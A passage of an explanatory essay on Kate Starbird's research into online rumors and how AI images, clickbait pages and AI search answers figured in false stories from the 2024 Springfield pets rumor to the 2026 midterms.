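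This frame was easy to apply to Springfield, Ohio, a town of about 58,000 people. On 8 July 2024, its city manager wrote to two senators asking for financial help and said the town's Haitian population had grown to between 15,000 and 20,000 over four years. Scripps News included the letter in its timeline of the rumor.

Late that summer, a local woman posted on Facebook that she suspected immigrants had eaten a neighbor's missing cat. Starbird thinks the story probably began when somebody misinterpreted a chicken cooking at a barbecue. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, interviewed the people involved and found only third-hand gossip, according to Political Wire's *How a Claim of Eating Pets Made It to the Debate Stage* (2024). The woman had posted in a private group and was "shocked" when Trump repeated the claim, The Daily Beast reported.

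The story spread on Facebook and then on X, where influencers with larger and larger audiences reposted it. On 9 September JD Vance, Trump's running mate, posted that, according to reports, people in the country illegally had abducted and eaten pets. Thompson reported in The New York Times that the post drew more than 10 million views. A spokesperson said Vance was relying on calls and emails from worried residents. Vance soon conceded that the rumor might turn out to be false but said it reflected a real danger to Americans, so in Starbird's terms he was willing to give up the evidence and keep the frame.

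At about this point, activists began using AI image generators to make memes of Trump saving pets, and pictures of him cuddling cats and ducks spread across X. Starbird said that Republican leaders and operatives amplified the memes and that Elon Musk, who owns X, endorsed them.

On 10 September Trump repeated the claim in his debate with Kamala Harris, before 67 million viewers. This brought the rumor new audiences, who cheered it on and often laughed at it. Late-night hosts joked about it, and people set Trump's words to music. Starbird told her audience months later she could still hear the jingle. The episode ended in bomb threats in Springfield.

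People disagree about how much the images contributed to the pet-eating rumor. Editor & Publisher's *How AI images of cats and ducks powered the pet-eating rumor mill* reported that the rumor "really got going" when AI images and video went viral, shortly before the debate. But Schneier said in a post-election PolitiFact article that AI had not driven the rumor.

The order of events gives Schneier's view some support. Vance and Trump told millions of people about the pets in words, and some of the memes did not use AI. Musk, for example, posted a screenshot from *The Simpsons* in which two children look at a cat's grave. But none of these accounts measures how many people first heard the rumor through an AI image, or whether the memes encouraged Trump to bring it up. Starbird said of the memes that "it worked for them", but she gave no figures either.

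### Why an obvious fake can help a false claim

A cartoonish picture of Trump hugging a duck could help the rumor even though few people could have mistaken it for a photograph. The joke makes sense only to someone who has heard that the ducks are in danger, and from whom, so people who shared the picture passed on the claim without having to state or defend it. Influencers in SharpieGate similarly protected themselves by phrasing their claims as questions.

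The images also gave supporters a way to take part. In OPB's *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season* (2024), DiResta compared them to the work of fans. She said that supporters make them to show they back a candidate, and that campaigns can repost them to seem in on the joke. Trump often reposted such images, including a supporter's AI image of him riding a lion, which appears in Michigan Public's *How AI-generated memes are changing the 2024 election* (2024). This fits Starbird and Tomson's comparison to improvised theater, in which an audience member can briefly join the show. With AI, people who can't draw or edit photographs can contribute a picture as well as a story.

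Tomson thought that images like these worked mainly by evoking feelings. Days before the election, she spoke to GeekWire (2024) about an AI image of Trump in a Pittsburgh Steelers jersey. Everyone knows that Trump does not play for the Steelers, she said, "but you feel something — and you can't fact-check a feeling." She contrasted the image with an AI robocall that had imitated a candidate's voice to mislead voters. The authorities could prosecute the robocall because it was illegal, but they have no such remedy for a picture that creates what she called an "ambience".

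Tomson's point applies less well to the pets memes, because they depended on a claim that journalists could check. They did, and found no evidence for it. But correcting the claim may not change how people feel about immigrants or Trump. Research on fact-checking supports this part of her argument. Simon and Altay, whose 2025 review appears below, cite studies in which fact-checks reliably reduced false beliefs but had a negligible effect on how people felt about candidates or intended to vote.

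Some people also keep sharing an image after they know it is synthetic. Michigan Public (2024) reported that one woman who had posted an AI-generated image of Hurricane Helene defended leaving it up because it was "emblematic of the trauma and pain people are living through". Her defense of the image as an expression of a deeper truth resembles the "deep story" that Prochaska and colleagues described.

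Some of the pet images were hostile. Two weeks after the debate, PolitiFact found AI images on Facebook that showed giant cats chasing Black people out of Springfield, and cats holding a press conference under a banner that read "Immigrants out". PolitiFact concluded from the comments that such images were reinforcing the myth among people who already believed it. Comments are weak evidence for this, because they don't show what people believed before they saw an image. Jonathan Nagler and Whitney Phillips, two academics whom PolitiFact consulted, made the more limited claim that the images alone were not the problem but could bring harmful stories more engagement when people paired them with hateful rhetoric.

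*Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers, political consultants and other creators left their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, to reduce their legal and reputational risks. The study presents this as an alternative to explanations based on the cost, quality and distribution of fakes, including Kapoor and Narayanan's. If the people who made the pets memes had the same motive, the lack of convincing fakes in the campaign is little evidence of how useful AI was to them.

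### How the center tracked rumors

The pets rumor fell outside the project run by Starbird's team, so her lecture did not draw on a systematic study of it. The Election Rumor Research Project covered rumors about election processes and procedures, such as how officials check voters' eligibility. The team told its student researchers to ignore "purely political rumors" and gave Taylor Swift's endorsement as an example. During the September debate, the researchers listened for remarks about noncitizen voters or mail-in ballots.

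Tomson, Starbird and colleagues (2025) described how the project worked in *Being Sensemakers*. It had 21 researchers and five support staff. Undergraduates worked two-hour "discovery" shifts, usually two a day, searching social media and logging relevant posts in a shared database. Graduate students worked three-hour "analysis" shifts, grouping the posts into rumors, graphing their spread and writing them up. The team added shifts as Election Day approached. Some write-ups took hours and others took more than a week.

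The team had much less data than in 2020 or 2022. It had once collected millions of tweets a day for free, but after Musk bought Twitter the price rose to $42,000 a month, and Starbird doubted that even this would buy anything like the old volume. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for studying public posts on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024. The team made do with several substitutes:

- For X, it used Brandwatch, a commercial tool for monitoring brands, which could still search posts in real time.
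- For TikTok, researchers set up accounts to represent different communities and scrolled through the videos that the app recommended to each.
- For Bluesky, doctoral students built their own monitoring feed, which was especially useful for finding rumors on the left.

Because people added posts to the database by hand, it did not give a representative picture of what Americans were seeing.

In one case in late September, an undergraduate noticed that an influencer had posted a screenshot of a message from Trump alleging that Democrats would cheat by using UOCAVA, the law that lets military personnel and other Americans abroad vote. A graduate student recognized the acronym from a calendar of voting deadlines that the team had compiled over the summer. Analysts traced the claim to articles that The Gateway Pundit had been publishing since early September and asked outside experts how registration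 under the law worked.

The researchers expected the rumor to spread because it combined something new, the obscure law, with the familiar theme of noncitizen voting. Little information about the law was available online, so people who searched for its acronym were likely to find the rumor. The Gateway Pundit could also cite a genuine Democratic memo about reaching 9 million overseas voters, though that figure greatly overstated how many there are.

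The rumor about overseas voting, like SharpieGate, did not depend on a convincing fake. The team published its analysis on 1 October, eight days after Trump's post. Within days, news emerged that Republican groups had filed lawsuits over overseas voting in three swing states, according to a Science profile of Starbird reprinted by 1619 Education.

Between September and December, the center's researchers appeared in more than 75 articles, interviews and news segments. The Election Integrity Partnership had sometimes reported posts to social media platforms, but the center's researchers did not. Starbird told Science that the aim was to help people such as election officials and judges understand why rumors spread and how they mislead, not necessarily to stop the rumors. She acknowledged that the effect of this work is hard to measure.

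### What Starbird said about the hurricanes

Hurricane Helene devastated western North Carolina in late September 2024, and Hurricane Milton was approaching Florida when Starbird spoke to the legal publication Lawfare on 9 October. OPB reported that AI images of animals stranded on roofs above the floodwater spread after the storms, but *Lies and Rumors After Hurricanes Helene and Milton* (Jurecic and Starbird, 2024) does not discuss AI.

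Starbird said rumors had become so prominent during disasters in part because influencers had gained large followings by posting outrageous claims during earlier crises and had partly displaced official sources. She added that platforms had made some effort to moderate false claims around 2020, but that the backlash may have left them worse than before. It seemed new to her that elected politicians were repeating conspiracy theories about the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

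She worried about how many people now heard such theories. If, for illustration, one believer in a thousand were prepared to act, she said, a tiny group would pose little danger to emergency workers, but a large group would be a serious risk. At that rate, 500 believers would probably include nobody ready to act, while 500,000 would include about 500.

Starbird said that things felt markedly worse than in the past, but called this "a vibe situation" because researchers no longer had the data to prove it.

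Her main concern was how the storms would affect voting. They had displaced people, closed polling places and destroyed identity documents in two potential swing states. She expected a first wave of rumors from confused voters who wanted to know where and how to vote. A second wave might follow if people who disliked the result cited emergency changes to voting as evidence of fraud. She advised officials to find out whether a rumor came from the affected community and, if it did, to clear up the confusion behind it and not just label it misinformation. She thought they should condemn rumors that outsiders spread for political gain.

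Starbird's other interviews from this period add little about AI. The Science profile does not quote her on the subject. In December she spoke to Tech Policy Press for *Towards Resilience* (Hendrix, 2024), whose published summary lists election rumors, the differences between left-wing and right-wing media, and changes in the research field, but not AI. Her silence suggests that she could explain most of what worried her that autumn without AI, but it is not evidence that she thought AI harmless, since the Lawfare interviewer never asked about it.

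### Counting AI fakes

Kapoor and Narayanan used evidence from 2024 to test their earlier prediction that AI would not cause a flood of effective misinformation. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in December 2024, they examined every case in a WIRED database of AI use in elections around the world. For each case, they recorded whether the person using AI meant to deceive and estimated the cost of making similar content without AI.

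They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Of the other 39, four were financial scams and 35 were attempts at political deception. In each of these deceptive cases, a voice actor, video editor or Photoshop expert could have produced something similar for a few hundred dollars at most. One video that WIRED had listed as AI-generated actually used a hired actor.

Their best-known example is the robocall in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. PolitiFact reported that the man who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. The call played a fixed recording, so a human impersonator could have voiced it.

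Cutting the cost from a few hundred dollars to one dollar makes little difference to a campaign or a foreign government, but it matters more to an ordinary supporter, who would probably not pay an artist $300 to draw Trump with a duck. Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison addresses whether a determined deceiver needs AI, not how many people make political images only because doing so is nearly free. That number could be important in participatory disinformation, where much of the material comes from ordinary people.

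Their categories also fit the pets memes poorly. They counted parody and satire as non-deceptive, so an obviously unreal picture of Trump rescuing a cat would probably fall in the non-deceptive half of their data, even though it promoted a false claim. They acknowledged that non-deceptive content can still be harmful. They also said they were studying outright false information rather than misleading frames, which are central to Starbird's account.

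The News Literacy Project, a nonprofit that teaches people to judge sources, found in a separate count that only 45 of 672 false or misleading examples about the election, or 7%, used AI. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the group's finding that "cheap fakes", which people make with ordinary editing or by misrepresenting old footage, were seven times as common as AI content. During the hurricanes, for instance, Fox News repeatedly aired a clip of Harris that stopped after she mentioned $750 in immediate aid, which made that seem like all the help available.

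These counts are good evidence that AI fakes were not the main kind of election falsehood. They are weaker evidence of how many people saw each fake, because one that reached ten million people counts the same as one that reached a hundred. The databases also include only cases that somebody noticed. The German Marshall Fund's list had 133 election deepfakes, though it covered a longer period than WIRED's.

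### Whether AI content changed votes

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed research on whether AI influenced the 2024 elections. Both had been skeptical of the idea since 2023, when they wrote *Misinformation reloaded?* with Mercier. They concluded that the predicted large effects had not occurred, and that politicians' willingness to lie and break norms mattered much more than AI. Starbird's account of the pets rumor, in which Trump and his allies set the frame and then repeated the claim, is consistent with this.

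Much of their case rests on how hard it is to persuade voters by any means. Campaigns and other groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US election cycle, yet experiments on political persuasion have found small effects or none.

| Experiments that Simon and Altay cite | Result |
|---|---|
| 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections | Average effect of zero on choice of candidate |
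| Eight months of social media advertising to 2 million persuadable voters | Small effects on turnout |
| Removal of political ads from Facebook and Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election | No detectable effect on turnout, polarization or views of the candidates |

If professional advertising barely changes votes, homemade pictures of Trump with a cat are unlikely to change many. The people who shared these pictures were mostly entertaining others who already agreed with them, not trying to win over undecided voters. It is therefore more relevant whether the memes made supporters more active, more hostile to Haitian immigrants or more willing to believe the next story about those immigrants. The experiments in the table did not test memes shared by friends and favorite influencers, and neither review measures the effect of such memes inside partisan communities.

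Daniel Schiff, who studies political deepfakes, thought some had been effective in another way. He told PolitiFact that they seemed to have stirred up hostility between the parties and helped entrench false impressions of candidates. This is an observation about how people used deepfakes, not an experimental result.

Slow effects on trust are even harder to detect. People who keep seeing synthetic images may begin to doubt real ones, and politicians can exploit this by dismissing genuine recordings as fake. Kapoor and Narayanan call such dismissals a real danger but leave them out of their analysis. An experiment that lasts six weeks or eight months could easily miss a change that takes several years. For reasons like these, Brookings warned that calling 2024 "the AI election that wasn't" was as hasty as predicting disaster had been.

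## AI-generated clickbait and trust in 2025 and 2026

Starbird opened her February 2025 lecture with the hurricane shark, which people had shared from 2012 to 2017. She then showed a picture from the previous month's Los Angeles fires and asked whether anyone could see what was wrong with it. An extra D in the lettering showed that an image generator had made it. She said such pictures and videos had filled online spaces during the fires. She called them AI slop, which is low-quality AI-generated content that people produce in bulk, usually to attract attention or advertising money.

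The incentive behind both pictures is the same. People post whatever will get attention because it brings followers and sometimes money, as it did for those who spread clickbait rumors after the 2013 Boston bombing. Starbird said the posts that rise to the top online are novel and make people laugh or get angry, but are not necessarily accurate. She thought these dynamics had "if anything, gotten worse".

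Image generators have made fake pictures easier to produce. People reused the same shark picture for five years, but now anyone can make a new picture for each disaster in minutes. New fakes are also harder to check because there are no older copies to find, as there are with a recycled picture.

Starbird blamed AI for only some of the false claims about the fires. Other rumors did not need synthetic images to start. Some people claimed that somebody had planned the fires, as others had claimed about the fires in Maui, and people spread hundreds of rumors that used the disaster for political gain.

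### A false story about a basketball coach

Starbird's most detailed discussion of AI content concerns women's basketball, which she once played professionally. In 2026 her team was studying how people use images on Facebook and Instagram to portray players in the WNBA, the women's professional league. She had told News Over Noise that fans see everything through their own frames, recalling that one of her parents thought she had never committed a foul. She said this makes sport a good place to study rumors, and that the research is less politically polarizing.

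In her abstract for a talk on the project (University of Washington, *Oct. 1*, 2026), Starbird wrote that influencers and political provocateurs exploit the league to get attention and fight a "culture war".

On 18 October 2026, Starbird found a post in her own Facebook feed about a well-known coach who had once led the Atlanta Dream. The team was playing in the WNBA finals at the time. According to the post, the coach was 83, had dementia and was losing her voice. Starbird (2026), in *Lies for Clicks*, concealed the coach's name to avoid feeding the rumor and explained why a quotation attributed to the coach's sister had to be false:

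- In the quotation, the coach "once played for the Atlanta Dream". She coached the team but never played for it.
- The sister supposedly thought the coach "far too young" for dementia, which makes no sense for a woman in her eighties.
- The sister supposedly blamed head injuries from football, but an American woman of that age would not have played organized football.

Starbird concluded that the quotation mixed AI-generated material about football concussions with AI-generated material about basketball. The supposed sister also mentions "our daughter", which fits this explanation because the phrase would make more sense coming from a football player's spouse.

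These errors discredit the quotation but don't prove that the coach is healthy. Starbird had simply found nothing to support the claim in the news or on the coach's own accounts.

The post came from Blue Lightning Hoops, a Facebook page with 12,000 followers. Someone had created the page in March 2025, supposedly to cover the player Angel Reese. Its main image showed a packed arena with hoops in the stands and only male fans, some holding basketballs. Starbird wondered whether any human had looked at the image before using it. After a day, the post about the coach had 25 reactions, one comment and three shares.

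### Why weak posts can pay

Starbird wrote about the post because it was a "transparently bad example" of a common pattern. "Content houses", as she calls them, constantly produce similar posts about the league. They choose people and teams already in the news, such as Reese or a finalist, and use sad or infuriating stories to get clicks.

Other investigations have found the same business on a larger scale. Paquet and Bridgman (2026) traced a network of 340 Facebook pages, run largely from Vietnam, that used AI to fabricate stories about politics, celebrities and sports. The stories drew users in Canada, the United States and Europe to fake news websites that earned money from ads. Lead Stories' *Beware Of Fake Fan Pages Spreading False Stories About Your Favorite Celebrities* (2025) described the same method in posts about a car crash that had supposedly injured Micky Dolenz of the Monkees.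 Each post linked to a website with ads.

These pages often publish false stories about illnesses and deaths. Fans of Gonzaga University's basketball team could read false stories that its coach had advanced brain cancer and that its former star John Stockton had died, according to RANGE Media's *John Stockton’s Not Dead*. These investigations make it likely that the post about the WNBA coach also had a commercial motive, but they don't establish who runs Blue Lightning Hoops or what it earns.

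A post with three shares might still be worth making. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each post sends 20 people to a website that earns $5 per thousand visits. One post then earns ten cents, far too little to pay a writer, but 10,000 posts a month earn $1,000, and software can write them for very little. The difficulty of distribution that Kapoor and Narayanan described matters less to a clickbait publisher, who can add up many small audiences, than to a political operative, who usually needs one claim to reach many people.

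Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported on a loose network of hoax pages that have tens of millions of followers in total and appear to be based mainly in Vietnam.

The post about the coach also differs from the election rumors Starbird had studied, because there was no real event to misinterpret and almost nobody joined in.

### Google's AI answer

The claim nevertheless also spread through Google. Starbird reported that anyone who searched for the coach's name and the word "dementia" now got an AI-generated card that repeated the claim and linked to the Facebook post.

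An AI search answer typically summarizes pages that match the search. A page about a made-up illness may be the only one that matches, because journalists have no reason to report that a coach does not have dementia. A similar gap in information helped the 2024 rumor about overseas voting spread.

The claim can spread this way without an influencer. A search engine can show it to people who have never heard of the page, and can keep doing so after the post has disappeared from everyone's feeds. People who see only the card miss the absurd quotation that would have warned them. Some will be searching because they doubt the rumor, and may take the card as confirmation.

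This is one search result, and Starbird gave no figure for how many people saw it. Most people who search for that combination of words have probably heard the rumor already, so the card may do more to convince them than to spread the rumor to new people. But the same weakness could matter for more important subjects. Hendrix (2026) noted in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions of people use AI chatbots, including to find information about elections.

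### From disinformation to propaganda

On News Over Noise in June 2026, Starbird said she increasingly uses "propaganda" as an umbrella term because "so much of this is hard to just put ...", and added, "especially with the onset of AI".

Starbird associates the word "disinformation" with Russia's deceptive campaigns of 2016. The word fits less well when many participants are sincere or don't care whether a claim is true. She said some people who shared the pets rumor believed it, while others shared it because it suited their politics or their view of immigrants.

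Starbird did not explain what AI adds to this difficulty, but judging by the pets memes, it may be pictures that are obviously unreal yet promote a false claim. Such a picture can be called "propaganda" without deciding whether it is a lie.

The new term also has limits. A fake story about a coach's illness has no evident political purpose, so it is hard to call propaganda. It fits better under Starbird's 2025 definition of disinformation, which includes falsehoods that people spread for financial gain.

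### Trust and self-government

Starbird most fears what happens when people give up on finding out what is true. In an interview for Art of Citizenry's *How rumors spread*, she said that citizens can't make decisions about self-governance "when people don't think they know what's going on".

Starbird gave the reasoning on News Over Noise. Early in her work on Russian disinformation, she read about the Soviet sphere, where falsehoods were so common that people stopped thinking they could know the truth. People who feel this way don't believe they know enough to vote. According to the theory she described, they then turn to more authoritarian leaders. "I hope that's not true," she said.

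In Starbird's argument, AI makes an existing problem worse. She said that "especially with AI", people find it very hard to say that they can trust the information they have. According to Bayne, in *Against Bullshit*, she spoke in another talk that year of an "epistemic disruption" in how people relate to text, images, video and audio. But she saw the underlying conflict as one between an economy that runs on attention and having an informed public, and she said she had no solution.

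The step from distrust to authoritarianism is the least certain part of Starbird's argument. Authoritarian rule could also cause distrust, or something else, such as corruption, could cause both. She presented the link as a theory and did not offer evidence that AI has already moved Americans along this path.

### Showing where content comes from

Starbird called for technology that works on top of existing platforms and shows people the origin and history of information. She wanted it to answer questions such as "Who created this?" and "How did it go viral?" This goes beyond labeling an image as AI-generated, which would not show a basketball fan who runs a page or why a post appeared in their feed.

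Facebook already offers some of this information, but Starbird's article shows that it is well hidden. To learn about Blue Lightning Hoops, she had to click "Sports team" below the page's description and then a link about transparency. Few people are likely to do this for every sad story they see.

Even visible provenance has limits. Google's card linked to its source, but a link only helps people who follow it and can judge what they find. Provenance tools would have done little about SharpieGate, in which a voter posted an authentic photograph of a real ballot, because a record of where a picture came from does not correct a faulty framing of what it shows.

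### What researchers can no longer measure

Starbird has few ways to find out how much AI has changed online rumors, because she has lost most of her access to data from X. She told News Over Noise that she could now download at most 10,000 posts a day, down from tens of millions, and had to pay for access.

At that rate, her team would need years to assemble some of the collections behind its earlier findings.

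| Collection | Posts | Days needed at 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | about 10 million | about 1,000 |
| Misleading stories about the 2020 election | over 49 million | over 4,900 |
| Rumors about the 2022 midterms | 1.81 million | 181 |
| SharpieGate, busiest 90 minutes | over 80,000 | over 8 |

A small sample is still enough for some questions, such as roughly what share of popular posts contain AI images, but it is much worse for tracing how a rumor began. A random sample of one post in a thousand would have about a 2% chance of including any of the 20 posts made up of the Arizona voter's early complaint about Sharpies and its 19 retweets. A spotlight graph drawn from such a sample would probably show the influencers but omit the person they amplified.

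Starbird acknowledged that she could no longer make broad claims about what happens on X. However, when she downloaded 10,000 posts about Olympic figure skating for a class exercise, she found the most visible ones so offensive that she was uncomfortable giving them to her master's students. This was a single download on one topic, and without the old data she can't compare it systematically with earlier years.

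### AI in the 2026 midterms

Political campaigns made AI content routine in 2026. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads. In early October, Franz and Ridout (2026) reported in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* that many ads did not disclose their use of AI because state disclosure laws vary.

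Some of the ads were deepfakes. In Texas, a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six ads with AI-generated content mocking James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate. PolitiFact reported that in one ad, a lifelike Talarico appears to call Jesus "a radical feminist".

After Talarico won the election, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. The heavy Republican losses make it unlikely that AI ads are decisive, but the ads may still have had a smaller effect, since Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes. The spending figure doesn't measure deception, because a campaign can use AI to make an honest ad.

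Starbird is not known to have commented on AI in these midterms. Her article on the coach came out about two weeks before the vote and was about basketball.

### Whether alarm about AI lowers trust

Warnings about AI could add to the distrust that Starbird fears. People who keep hearing that they can't trust what they see may start to doubt accurate reports as well as fakes. Simon and Altay see the public discussion of AI and elections as part of a "cycle of technology panics", in which people overestimate what a new technology will do.

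Alarm is widespread. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) reports a March 2026 Marist poll in which 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. This isn't evidence that people were panicking, since Citizens for Sanity's ads showed that the expectation was reasonable, and a person can expect misinformation without thinking that it will decide an election. The poll also can't separate the effect of warnings from the effect of seeing fakes.

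Some doubt would exist even without warnings, because people with something to hide can use AI to create doubt. Rigot (2026), writing with Mahsa Alimardani, argues in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that generative AI lets every side in a war replace documented facts with permanent doubt. The article opens with the US strikes that hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Keeping quiet about AI would not stop a government from calling genuine footage fake, and might leave the public less prepared when it did.

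The kind of warning probably matters. Telling people to be suspicious of everything puts the whole burden on them. Russell (2026) describes new research on the limits and drawbacks of constant skepticism in *Who Bears the Costs of Fake AI Images and Misinformation Online?* Starbird's interviews include some sweeping statements about how hard it has become to trust anything. Her article about the coach is more useful to a worried reader because it points out specific errors and shows where to look up a page's history.

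AI may even help with specific warnings. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested AI-written articles and chatbot conversations that prepare people for election rumors. Savat (2026), in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*, reports that the approach works against misinformation and could keep pace with false stories as they spread. These warnings are about specific rumors, so their success does not show whether general warnings about AI do harm. An experiment could test that by giving some people general warnings about AI and others none, then asking both groups whether they believe genuine news footage.
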